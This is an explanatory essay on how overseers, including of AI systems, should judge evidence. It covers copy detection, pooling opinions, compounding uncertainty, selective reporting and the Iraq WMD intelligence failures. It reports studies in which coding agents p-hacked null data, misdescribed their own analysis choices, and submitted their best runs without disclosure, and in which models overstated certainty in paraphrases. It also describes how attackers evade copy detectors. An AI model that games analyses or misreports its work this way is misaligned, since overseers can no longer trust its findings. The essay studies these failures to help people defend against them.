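The test flags the later report as a copy if its novelty, *N*, is below 0.4. Suppose a story about the chemical plant names the plant, its manager, the date and the quantity of the ingredient. A later story with those four items and one new name has a novelty of 1/5, or 0.2, so the test flags it. If three of its five items were new, its novelty would be 0.6 and the story would pass.

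The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. But the models were told to keep every name and number, which makes their rewrites easier to catch. When one model was also told to add a few invented details, the share caught fell from 91% to 74%. The test also ignores what a report claims about the names in it, so it treats "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as the same.

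The test did much worse on articles that journalists had based on a common source, such as one press release or one interview. It flagged only 17% of these, because journalists add names and figures. Simply matching runs of words ranked these pairs better, because some of the articles kept long passages from the source, but it had missed every AI rewrite. No single measure that Metales and colleagues tried worked well on both AI rewrites and journalists' articles.

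Even an imperfect detector can be useful, because AI models often treat repetition as confirmation. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles and AI rewrites of them, and grouped these with both tests. They then asked an AI judge which claims to accept, showing it either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each group. With phi4, a small open model, as the judge, the shares of claims it accepted were:

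| Claims | Every report shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprinted articles | 57% | 9% |
| Lies in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% |
| Lies in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Lies from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same word-matching test to find those reprints. The rewrites don't have that problem. A smaller model, Llama 3.2, also accepted far fewer copied lies, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had led it to accept many of those too.

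An attacker can gain by sending more copies, since any copy that the detector misses looks like a new source. In a separate trial on 20 groups of ten plain rewrites, the entity-novelty test missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses were independent, 46% of the groups would contain at least one. In fact only 15% did, because the misses were concentrated in rewrites of a few articles. (One model wrote all the rewrites, so other attackers may do better.)

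### Shared mistakes

An older method compares errors instead of wording. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) likens it to how teachers catch copying in a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same odd wrong answers probably didn't work alone, whereas matching right answers may just mean that both studied.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into a calculation. Suppose two online bookshops list the authors of the same books. A shop working alone is right about 80% of them, each book has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a shop that copies takes 80% of its entries from the other. For any one book, the probabilities are:

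| The two listings | If independent | If one shop copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

We start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that one shop copies from the other. If the shops agree on three books and are right about all three, the probability rises only to 30%. If one of the three shared answers is wrong, it rises to 99.3%.

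The ratio of 400 depends on the shops being fairly accurate, because inaccurate sources more often make the same mistake by chance. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that are usually wrong give the same false capital for a US state, and the ratio is only about 49.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on listings from 877 real bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. Taking the most common answer gave the right authors for 71 of them. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83, and giving more weight to accurate shops as well raised it to 87.

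The method uses shared wrong answers to identify copying, but it can't count votes for the right answer until it has identified which sources copied. Dong and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a guess and alternates between estimating which answers are right and which sources copied until the results settle. In a small example with five lists of researchers' employers, it first put the probability of dependence between two lists at 87% because they shared three answers. After it classified those answers as true, the probability fell to 18%, while the probabilities for the three lists that shared false answers stayed above 95%.

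Looking for shared mistakes can reveal copying, but a source that copies a good one is hard to catch because there are few mistakes to share, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. The method can also mistake independent sources for copiers. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) tested it on websites that list flight times and stock prices. For flights, discounting likely copies raised the share of correct values from 86.4%, for a simple vote, to 94.3%. For stocks, it lowered the share from 90.8% to 89.2%. The software counted values very close to the truth as mistakes, so it took independent sites with the same slight discrepancy for copiers. The researchers themselves found groups of copying sites through identical page layouts, other sites' logos and searches that redirected to another site.

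People can also evade the method deliberately. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 sources plus a group of liars who all gave the same false answer to one question. When the liars copied all their other answers from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't get the lie accepted. But four were enough if their leader was accurate on every other question and the rest copied only 80% of their other answers. Getting five lies accepted took more than 700 such liars, but an attacker needs only one accepted lie to produce a false conclusion about a chemical plant.

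An overseer may have too few answers to compare. Dong and colleagues found likely copiers among pairs of bookshops that listed at least ten of the same books, but five reports about one plant may share only a few checkable details. A distinctive error, such as the same wrong container number in two statements, would still be strong evidence of a link. One witness may have copied the other, or both may have used the same faulty document. With AI readers, two copies of one model may also have made the same misreading. In any of these cases, the overseer should give the two reports less weight than two independent ones.

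### When the reports show no connection

Comparing the content of two reports is much better at revealing a shared source than at ruling one out. The entity-novelty test flagged 17% of the pairs that journalists had based on a common source and 1% of the independent pairs. A flag is therefore about 17 times as probable if two reports share a source, though this figure is rough because it rests on a single false alarm. But 83% of the same-source pairs passed, along with 99% of the independent ones, so a pass is only 1.2 times as probable if the reports are independent. An overseer who began with even odds would be about 95% sure of a shared source after a flag, but only 55% sure of independence after a pass.

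Colluding sources are the extreme case. In the experiment with phi4, grouping the reports made almost no difference when two outlets coordinated their lies without copying each other, because there was no copying to detect. Metales and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest using evidence outside the articles' text, such as who owns the outlets and when each published.

Ownership records wouldn't reveal that two former employees of the plant had met and agreed on a lie. Each could tell it in different words and with different details, so their statements might be indistinguishable from those of two honest witnesses. The inspectors would have to find out that the two had met, or ask them separately about something they hadn't rehearsed.

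## What else goes wrong when evidence is combined?

Inspectors who know which reports are independent can still reach the wrong conclusion. They may combine the reports by the wrong rule, treat a guess as a fact, or never see the evidence that somebody left out.

### Averaging and multiplying

Averaging experts' opinions can understate their combined evidence. Suppose two experts each start out 50% sure that the plant makes the banned chemical. They study independent evidence, and both end up 80% sure. Their odds rose from 1:1 to 4:1, so each expert found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 16:1, or 94%. Averaging the two opinions gives only 80%.

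There are three common rules for combining opinions. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds, and Bayesian multiplication multiplies the likelihood ratios behind the opinions. If the experts' probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their odds are *o*₁ and *o*₂, and they both started from odds of *o*₀, the rules are:

$$\text{linear: } p=\frac{p_1+p_2}{2} \qquad \text{logarithmic: } o=\sqrt{o_1\,o_2} \qquad \text{multiplication: } o=\frac{o_1\,o_2}{o_0}$$

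| The experts' opinions, starting from 50% | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 50% and 99% | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, one expert found nothing relevant and stayed at 50%. This gives no reason to doubt the other expert, but both kinds of averaging lower the result. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that a fixed-weight average of different forecasts is under-confident.

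Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that multiplication is right only if the experts had different information. If two experts both reached 80% by reading the same file, multiplication would count that file twice and give 94%. For experts who interpret the same information differently, Dietrich and List favour logarithmic pooling, because it gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after the pooling. Suppose two experts are at 20% and 80%, and both then learn of a report with a likelihood ratio of 4. Logarithmic pooling gives 80% in either order. Linear pooling gives 80% if the group averages first, but 72% if each expert updates first.

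Dietrich and List find no comparable argument that linear pooling is a good way to reach the truth. They defend it as a fair procedure, which may be what a committee needs when it must speak for members who disagree. When experts share some but not all of their evidence, none of the three rules is correct without modification.

Multiplying two experts' odds also requires dividing by their shared starting odds, *o*₀. If both experts began at 10% and independent evidence moved each of them to 25%, the right answer is 50%. Somebody who forgot to divide would multiply 1 to 3 by 1 to 3 and get 1 to 9, which is 10% again, and would conclude that two incriminating findings had cancelled out.

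An auditor can often guess the combination rule by comparing the output with the inputs. A combined figure higher than any expert's own needs proof that the experts had separate evidence. If they did, and the combined figure is just the average of theirs, it is probably too cautious.

### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Multiplying can go badly wrong when sources contradict each other. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, gives a version in which one doctor thinks a patient has a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another doctor thinks there is a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour.

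Zadeh was criticising Dempster's rule, which is part of a theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. In that theory, a source can give weight to a set of possibilities, such as "meningitis or a tumour", without dividing it between them. Dempster's rule multiplies each of one source's weights by each of the other's and assigns the product to the possibilities that the two sets share. If the sets share none, the rule discards the product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they total 100%.

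For the two doctors, the products are:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Concussion | 98.01% | No |
| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.99% | No |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.99% | No |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.01% | Yes |

The rule discards 99.99% of the total and scales the remaining 0.01% up to 100%. By this rule, the patient certainly has a brain tumour, although both doctors thought that very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had put the chance of a tumour at one in a million.

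Shafer's reply appears in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (Cohen, 2013), a paper from the mid-1980s that was put online much later. If both doctors are perfectly reliable, the conclusion is correct, because the first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, leaving only the tumour. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the doctors' figures are likelihoods. Real experts are fallible, so Shafer would first *discount* each doctor's opinion, moving some of its weight to "any of the three".

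Cohen works through the discounting with the same figures, for two analysts who disagree about an object in a photograph. In the doctors' terms, with two of the other repairs that *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares, the results are:

| Method | Tumour | Meningitis | Concussion | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
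| Same, after discounting by 1% and 2% | 1.3% | 66% | 32% | 0.7% |
| Same, after discounting by 29% and 30% | 0.8% | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Yager's rule | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 99.99% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 99.99%, mostly "meningitis or concussion" |

A tiny discount removes the absurd answer. But in the second row, meningitis is twice as probable as concussion only because the first doctor is rated 99% reliable and the second 98%, and nobody can measure a doctor's reliability that precisely. Cohen's deeper objection is that Shafer wants reliability judged as if nobody knew what the sources had reported, even though a flat contradiction between them is a good reason to trust both less.

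Other critics reject the defence. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that discounting is a patch applied after the rule has already given a bad answer, and *DSmT* objects that one defender, Rolf Haenni, solved a modified example instead of Zadeh's. Zadeh himself came to favour restricting when the rule applies. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) requires that the sources be able to summarise one common set of data without conflict. *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) argues that no such restriction is necessary if each source's weights are probabilities conditional on that source's evidence.

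Whoever is right about the theory, a large amount of conflict is a warning sign. A system that reports "tumour, 100%" should also report that it discarded 99.99% of the total weight to reach that result. Cohen would treat conflict that large as a reason to recheck the assumptions. For example, one of the doctors may have looked at another patient's scan, and no formula for combining the two opinions would reveal that.

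### Guesses that turn into facts

Many conclusions depend on earlier conclusions. To show that the plant supplied a foreign buyer, an AI system might argue that the plant makes the chemical, that a certain container held it, that the container reached a port, and that the buyer collected it there. Say that each step is 90% likely given the ones before, and that the conclusion fails if any step does. All four steps then hold with a probability of

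$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$$

Suppose a conclusion depends on seven steps in a row, and each is 90% likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all seven are right is about 48%. A system that treats each step as settled before it starts the next will report 90%, which is the figure for the last step alone. This error is called *layering*, and investigators found it in the US estimate of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

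The words "given the ones before" matter because multiplying the four steps' separate probabilities gives too low an answer if the steps tend to be true or false together. A conclusion can also be true when a step is false. Suppose an intermediate judgment is 70% likely, and the conclusion is 90% likely if that judgment is true and 20% likely if it is false. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Treating the intermediate judgment as a fact would again give 90%.

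Chains of AI agents are prone to layering because of what gets lost between agents. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a researcher agent passes text to an analyst agent, then the text goes to a writer and a reviewer. Each agent gets only the previous agent's text, without confidence scores, records of origin or the source documents, so a claim the analyst was 90% sure of can reach the writer with no sign of doubt.

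Asking every agent for a confidence score doesn't solve this if each score covers only that agent's own step. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes these separate estimates from uncertainty that a system carries forward and updates. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that agents pass on a representation of doubt taken from their internal states. That might help the next agent, but an overseer couldn't read it and would still need a probability stated as a number.

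A reader can run one check on those figures in seconds. If a conclusion depends on several steps all being true, it can't be more probable than the least probable step. If the system gives 90% for the whole argument and 80% for one necessary step, it has made a mistake somewhere.

### Evidence that somebody chose

The five reports about the plant justified 96% because each had a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose the system had looked for ten signs of that kind, found five, and reported only those. Guilty plants show each sign 60% of the time and innocent plants 20% of the time. A sign is therefore missing at 40% of guilty plants and 80% of innocent ones, so each missing sign has a ratio of ½. The five that the system left out divide the odds by 32:

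$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3^5 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Odds of 0.84 to 1 are a probability of 46%. The inspectors should therefore put the probability at 46%, not 96%, even though all five reports are genuine and independent and the system weighed each one correctly.

A missing report counts as evidence only to the extent that somebody would have found and reported the sign if it were there. If nobody looked for the other five signs, the missing reports have a ratio of 1 and the inspectors can stay at 96%. If there was an even chance that somebody checked for a given sign and would have reported it, the probability of no report is 70% for a guilty plant and 90% for an innocent one, a ratio of 0.78.

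The search also changes the value of the reports that do arrive. If a system checks ten signs and reports any that it finds, it will report something about 99.99% of guilty plants and 89% of innocent ones. An overseer who learns only that it found something should use a ratio of 1.12, not 3. The overseer should ask how likely *this search* was to produce such a report if the plant were innocent.

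AI agents that analyse data can search through many possible analyses. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%.

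Those rates limit how much evidence such a finding can provide. Even if an agent always found a significant result when the effect was real, finding one 88% of the time when it wasn't would limit the likelihood ratio to 1/0.88, or about 1.14. The limit for the honest test would be 20.

The agents' own accounts were unreliable. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On a different dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis every time.

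Unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore rerun it on many subsamples of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis. If it picks that analysis twice as often on subsamples where the result looks favourable as it does overall, they double the p-value, the usual measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. A p-value of 0.03 then becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The method takes many runs, though, and can't correct for a person who rewords the instructions until a good result appears.

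A finished report may contain no sign of selection. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found that two AI systems that carry out and write up research both favoured experiments with good scores on the test data, even when their other scores were weak. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers detected flaws with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy was 74%. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best, and mentioned this in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection.

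Selection can also happen without any preference for a result. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an early supporting document may lead a research agent to search for similar ones and stop before it finds the counterevidence. Every citation in its report can still be accurate. The researchers gave a public research agent a fixed pool of documents for each of 36 tasks, and scored each document from −1 (against a claim) to 1 (for it). Putting the supporting documents first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the first two documents the agent read by 0.58.

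Xiao and colleagues correct for this with a log of how likely the agent was to choose each document, plus a prediction of what every document in the pool would show. Their method cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of the gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own. On a set of medical reviews, the method improved accuracy by only 9%. It also needs a list of the documents the agent could have read. If the agent had no chance of reaching 30% of them, the method can only give a range, and the missing documents alone make that range 0.6 points wide on a scale that spans 2 points.

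### Caveats that wear off

Laboratories and analysts use words like "may" and "suggests" to show how strong their evidence is. If the laboratory wrote that the river sample "may contain" the banned chemical, the inspectors might rightly use a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise their probability from 10% to 25%. If a summary changed "may contain" to "contains", they might use a ratio of 10 and raise it to 53%.

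In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models change how certain a text sounds. In one example, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase gave it as the cause. Most of the five models in the main test were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a text more certain as less certain. Llama 3.3 was an exception, and more often weakened the radiologists' statements.

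When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one pass and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change happened in the first pass. Another AI model judged which version sounded more certain, but its judgments matched the consensus of human readers better than the average reader's did.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, helped only partly. The models became about as likely to weaken a statement as to strengthen it, but they still changed the certainty of roughly 40% of the scientific findings. An overseer who looked only at the average change in certainty would think the problem was solved. Belem and colleagues also found no consistent improvement with larger models.

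A minority opinion is easier to lose than a hedge, because a summary can omit it and still read well. If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the opinion, it has only a 51% chance of remaining after three successive summaries. Once it is lost, people working from later summaries can't restore it without going back to an earlier version.

An auditor can't easily tell from the final text whether a "may" has been dropped from a claim. For the few claims that a conclusion depends on most, the auditor can compare the wording with the original. In the plant's case, that means reading the laboratory's own report on the river water, including any note from a technician who disagreed.

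## What did the inquiries into intelligence failures find?

In October 2002, five months before the US invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of document. They jointly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, a search team, the Iraq Survey Group, found a few chemical munitions from before 1991 but no sign of biological weapons, new chemical weapons or a revived nuclear programme.

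Three official inquiries then worked backwards from the error. In July 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that conclusions in the estimate went beyond the reporting behind them, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Five days later, Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004). The most detailed public account of the American evidence is the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reported in 2005. Its investigators had both the estimate and the files behind it, so we can compare what the estimate's readers saw with what the agencies knew.

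### Curveball

The biological claim came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, whose name the National Security Archive (2007) gives as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. He described factories on trucks that made biological agents and moved to escape inspectors. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. It passed its notes to Defense HUMINT, the Pentagon's service for human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

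Defense HUMINT thought its job was to pass on what Curveball said, and left it to the CIA's analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts had never met him and could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They thought it was, and the estimate described him as a defector whom the agencies deemed credible. According to the WMD Commission, this apparently meant only that the kind of factory he described could work, but an ordinary reader would have thought that somebody had checked whether he was reliable.

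The estimate also attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four:

| Source | Reports on mobile factories | What the agencies learned |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | He made it up; the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | He was a fabricator, according to a notice of May 2002 |
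| A fourth source | 1 | By 2005 they still didn't know who had supplied the information |

The failure in the third row is the hardest to excuse, because the notice went out five months before the estimate. Defense HUMINT never withdrew the report or attached the notice to it electronically, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which reports it covered. By July they were using the report again.

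In December 2002 a CIA official listed the reasons for trusting Curveball, most of which were weaker than they looked. His account was detailed, and technical intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi papers that discussed mobile fermentation, American contractors had built his design and it worked, and a second émigré told a similar story. But an engineer who had worked in Iraq could describe real buildings and a workable design whether or not anyone had ever built the trucks, so these details have a likelihood ratio close to 1. One CIA officer made much the same objection at a heated meeting, arguing that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places, and that he could have taken some of the rest from public sources.

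One check could have distinguished a true account from an invented one, and it contradicted his. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly took. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. When satellite images didn't show another mobile unit at a site the second asylum seeker had named, the analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it.

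They were right that Iraq hid things, but there is a limit to how far that excuse can go. For any hypothesis *H* and any possible observation *E*,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H\mid E) + P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

The probability that the trucks exist, before anyone looks, is the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a picture of the trucks would have raised that probability, an empty picture must lower it, at least slightly. Suppose Iraq had a 90% chance of hiding any trucks from a satellite. An empty picture would then be 90% probable if the trucks existed and 100% probable if they didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Skilled concealment can leave an empty picture as only weak evidence against the trucks, but it can't turn the picture into evidence for them.

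Doubts about Curveball grew milder as they moved up the CIA. In autumn 2002 a representative of the service that had questioned him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator. By December an officer in that division was writing that he had been "embellishing, a bit". A memo the next day cited an exhaustive review that had found him credible, and left the remaining questions until later in the text. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the mobile factories to the United Nations in February 2003, heard none of it. (The CIA's director and deputy director at the time both denied that the division chief had warned them.)

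The warning given at the lunch may have come too late for the estimate, but other warnings came in time. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's reporting, but that he behaved like a typical fabricator.

The division chief told the investigators that he had thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The officers who knew how weak the source was didn't know how much depended on him, and the analysts who did know trusted him. A reader of the estimate couldn't have known that the source was weak or that so much depended on him.

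### The aluminium tubes

The main evidence for the nuclear claim was genuine. Iraq had tried to buy a very large number of high-strength aluminium tubes, and the agencies had samples. The agencies disagreed about whether the tubes were for rockets or for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The CIA thought the tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. It drew confidence from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who considered it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's 81-millimetre rocket, whose tubes had the same alloy, dimensions and wall thickness as the ones Iraq was trying to buy. Iraq had declared that rocket to inspectors in 1996, and the US Department of Energy had circulated the measurements in August 2001.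 One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought that the tubes would make poor centrifuges. Producing one bomb a year would take 10,000 to 14,000 such machines, and Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run. The estimate also treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the department $19.27 a tube, even without the tight tolerances that Iraq wanted. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* quotes the Senate committee's finding that the first reports of the CIA's own tests were misleading and in some cases wrong.

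A reader of the estimate could see that Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes. It was much harder to see that the agencies who agreed on the conclusion had incompatible reasons for it:

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
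| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| State | No | No | No |

If each row has one vote, the majority rejects both reasons for the conclusion but still accepts the conclusion. (In the real count, two more agencies sided with the CIA on the tubes.) The investigators thought that Energy was right about the tubes and that the CIA was right to find the rest of the evidence too thin. Together, those two opinions lead to State's answer. An overseer who hears that most agencies, or most AI models, support a conclusion should therefore ask whether they support it for the same reason.

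An analyst at the US Department of Energy later conceded that the department hadn't wanted to say, just before the war, that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission nevertheless found no evidence that political pressure had changed any agency's judgment.

Where an admission appears also matters. The 90-page estimate stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before it acknowledged, on page 13, that analysts knew even less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

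### More pictures, more trucks

The claim about chemical weapons depended on satellite photographs of a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Analysts took the trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, then concluded from that one interpretation, by the layering described earlier, that Iraq had restarted production. They thought they saw more of this truck activity from March 2002.

The United States also began photographing many more suspected Iraqi weapons sites at that time, including depots that satellites had not regularly covered before. Its imaging of these sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. A truck that is at a depot on 40% of days will appear, on average, in two of five pictures and four of ten. The analysts hadn't realised how much the collection had changed, so they couldn't have warned a reader about it.

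Some chemical analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons left, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. One of them told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological warfare] confidence". The estimate covered the two programmes separately, so a reader would naturally have taken each as some independent evidence about Saddam Hussein's intentions, but both assessments relied partly on Curveball's fabrications.

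### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, an allied service gave the CIA three reports about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One included the purported text of an agreement for 500 tons. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the sale. A former prime minister of Niger told him that he knew of no such contract, but that he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he believed wanted to discuss uranium.

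According to a passage of the Senate report printed in The Washington Times (2004), most analysts thought Wilson's trip made the original reports more believable. That makes sense only if we separate the claim that Iraq had wanted uranium from the claim that it had signed a deal. The meeting was some evidence for the first, while the former prime minister's denial was evidence against the second. Anyone who recorded both under "the Niger story" would have missed that they were evidence about different claims.

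The estimate stated that Iraq was vigorously seeking uranium. It attributed the Niger plan to a foreign service, noted that analysts couldn't confirm whether Iraq had obtained any uranium, and left the subject out of its main judgments. A careful reader could therefore tell that the claim was uncertain, but neither the reader nor the CIA could see where the foreign service had got its information.

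Days later an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the deal. The State Department's analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA took months to examine them and kept citing the original reports during that time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it saw them. One document referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three original reports came from the forged documents, and withdrew the reports in April 2003.

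By that time President Bush had told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraq's search for uranium in Africa. The Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that the British evidence was separate from the forged documents and called the claim well-founded. It found that Britain had intelligence from several sources about the purpose of an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999. It also found that Britain had not received the forged documents when it made its assessment, so the forgery could not undermine that assessment.

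The second reason isn't enough on its own, because somebody can rely on a forgery without having seen it. The CIA hadn't seen the documents either when it received its three reports, yet the reports came from them. The first reason is better, because the committee had read the intelligence, but nobody outside could test it. According to the website of the British MP Lynne Jones, the government attributed its evidence to another country's intelligence service. Iraq told the UN inspectors that its envoy had gone to Niger to invite the president to Baghdad, and the Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

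Allied intelligence services can easily count the same source twice, because they share conclusions but keep their sources secret. The WMD Commission thought this sharing helped explain why Western services had seemed so unanimous about Iraq. At a meeting in 2001, every service present judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. A later memo listed foreign services' approval among the reasons to believe him, even though they had all been assessing the same man's story.

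Britain's own sources weren't much better. BASIC (2018), a British security think tank, notes that the Senate committee found faults in what defectors had told the Americans, but Butler's committee did not think relying too much on defectors and émigrés was a major cause of the weaknesses in Britain's human intelligence. Still, The Independent reports that checks after the war cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources. One of the doubtful reports was the source of the government's best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Intelligence analysts had judged that the report referred to moving battlefield munitions to nearby units. The government's published dossier left that out, and some newspapers took the claim to be about missiles.

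### Would better methods have changed the answer?

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), argues that better methods would have made the agencies less confident but wouldn't have reversed their conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors ever since, so the most likely explanation was that he still had something to hide. The WMD Commission largely accepts this, but it criticises analysts for letting a reasonable starting assumption harden until they wanted proof that Iraq had no such weapons, and for not admitting how little they knew.

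To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Iraq's history alone justified a 70% probability that it had hidden weapons, or odds of 7 to 3, and that the trucks, tubes and defectors together seemed to multiply the odds by 10, raising the probability to 96%. Discarding that bad evidence returns us to 70%, where "probably" is still the right word, which is Jervis's point. But we should also count the evidence that analysts explained away. If years of failed searches were half as likely with hidden weapons as without them, the odds fall to 7 to 6, or 54%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much failed searches should count as evidence against hidden weapons when the government was good at hiding things. Even on Jervis's view, a leader deciding whether to go to war might act differently at 70% than at 96%.

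Investigators already know the answer when they review the evidence, so they can mistake a minor detail for a missed warning. A US official who met Curveball in May 2000 reported that the source had a terrible hangover. That looks like a warning now, but a hangover is weak evidence that someone is lying. By contrast, analysts should have checked the wall, the notice about the fabricator and the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket whatever the truth turned out to be. Each was in at least one agency's files before October 2002.

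Governments also rarely set up commissions to investigate successes. If ten estimates each rest on one unverified source and nine turn out to be right, a commission will probably investigate only the tenth.

### The search for bin Laden

By spring 2011 the CIA had traced a courier who had worked for Osama bin Laden to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The compound had unusually high walls and no telephone or internet connection, and the residents burned their rubbish. One family there never seemed to leave, and a tall man sometimes walked in the courtyard. No source had identified him, and no photograph showed his face.

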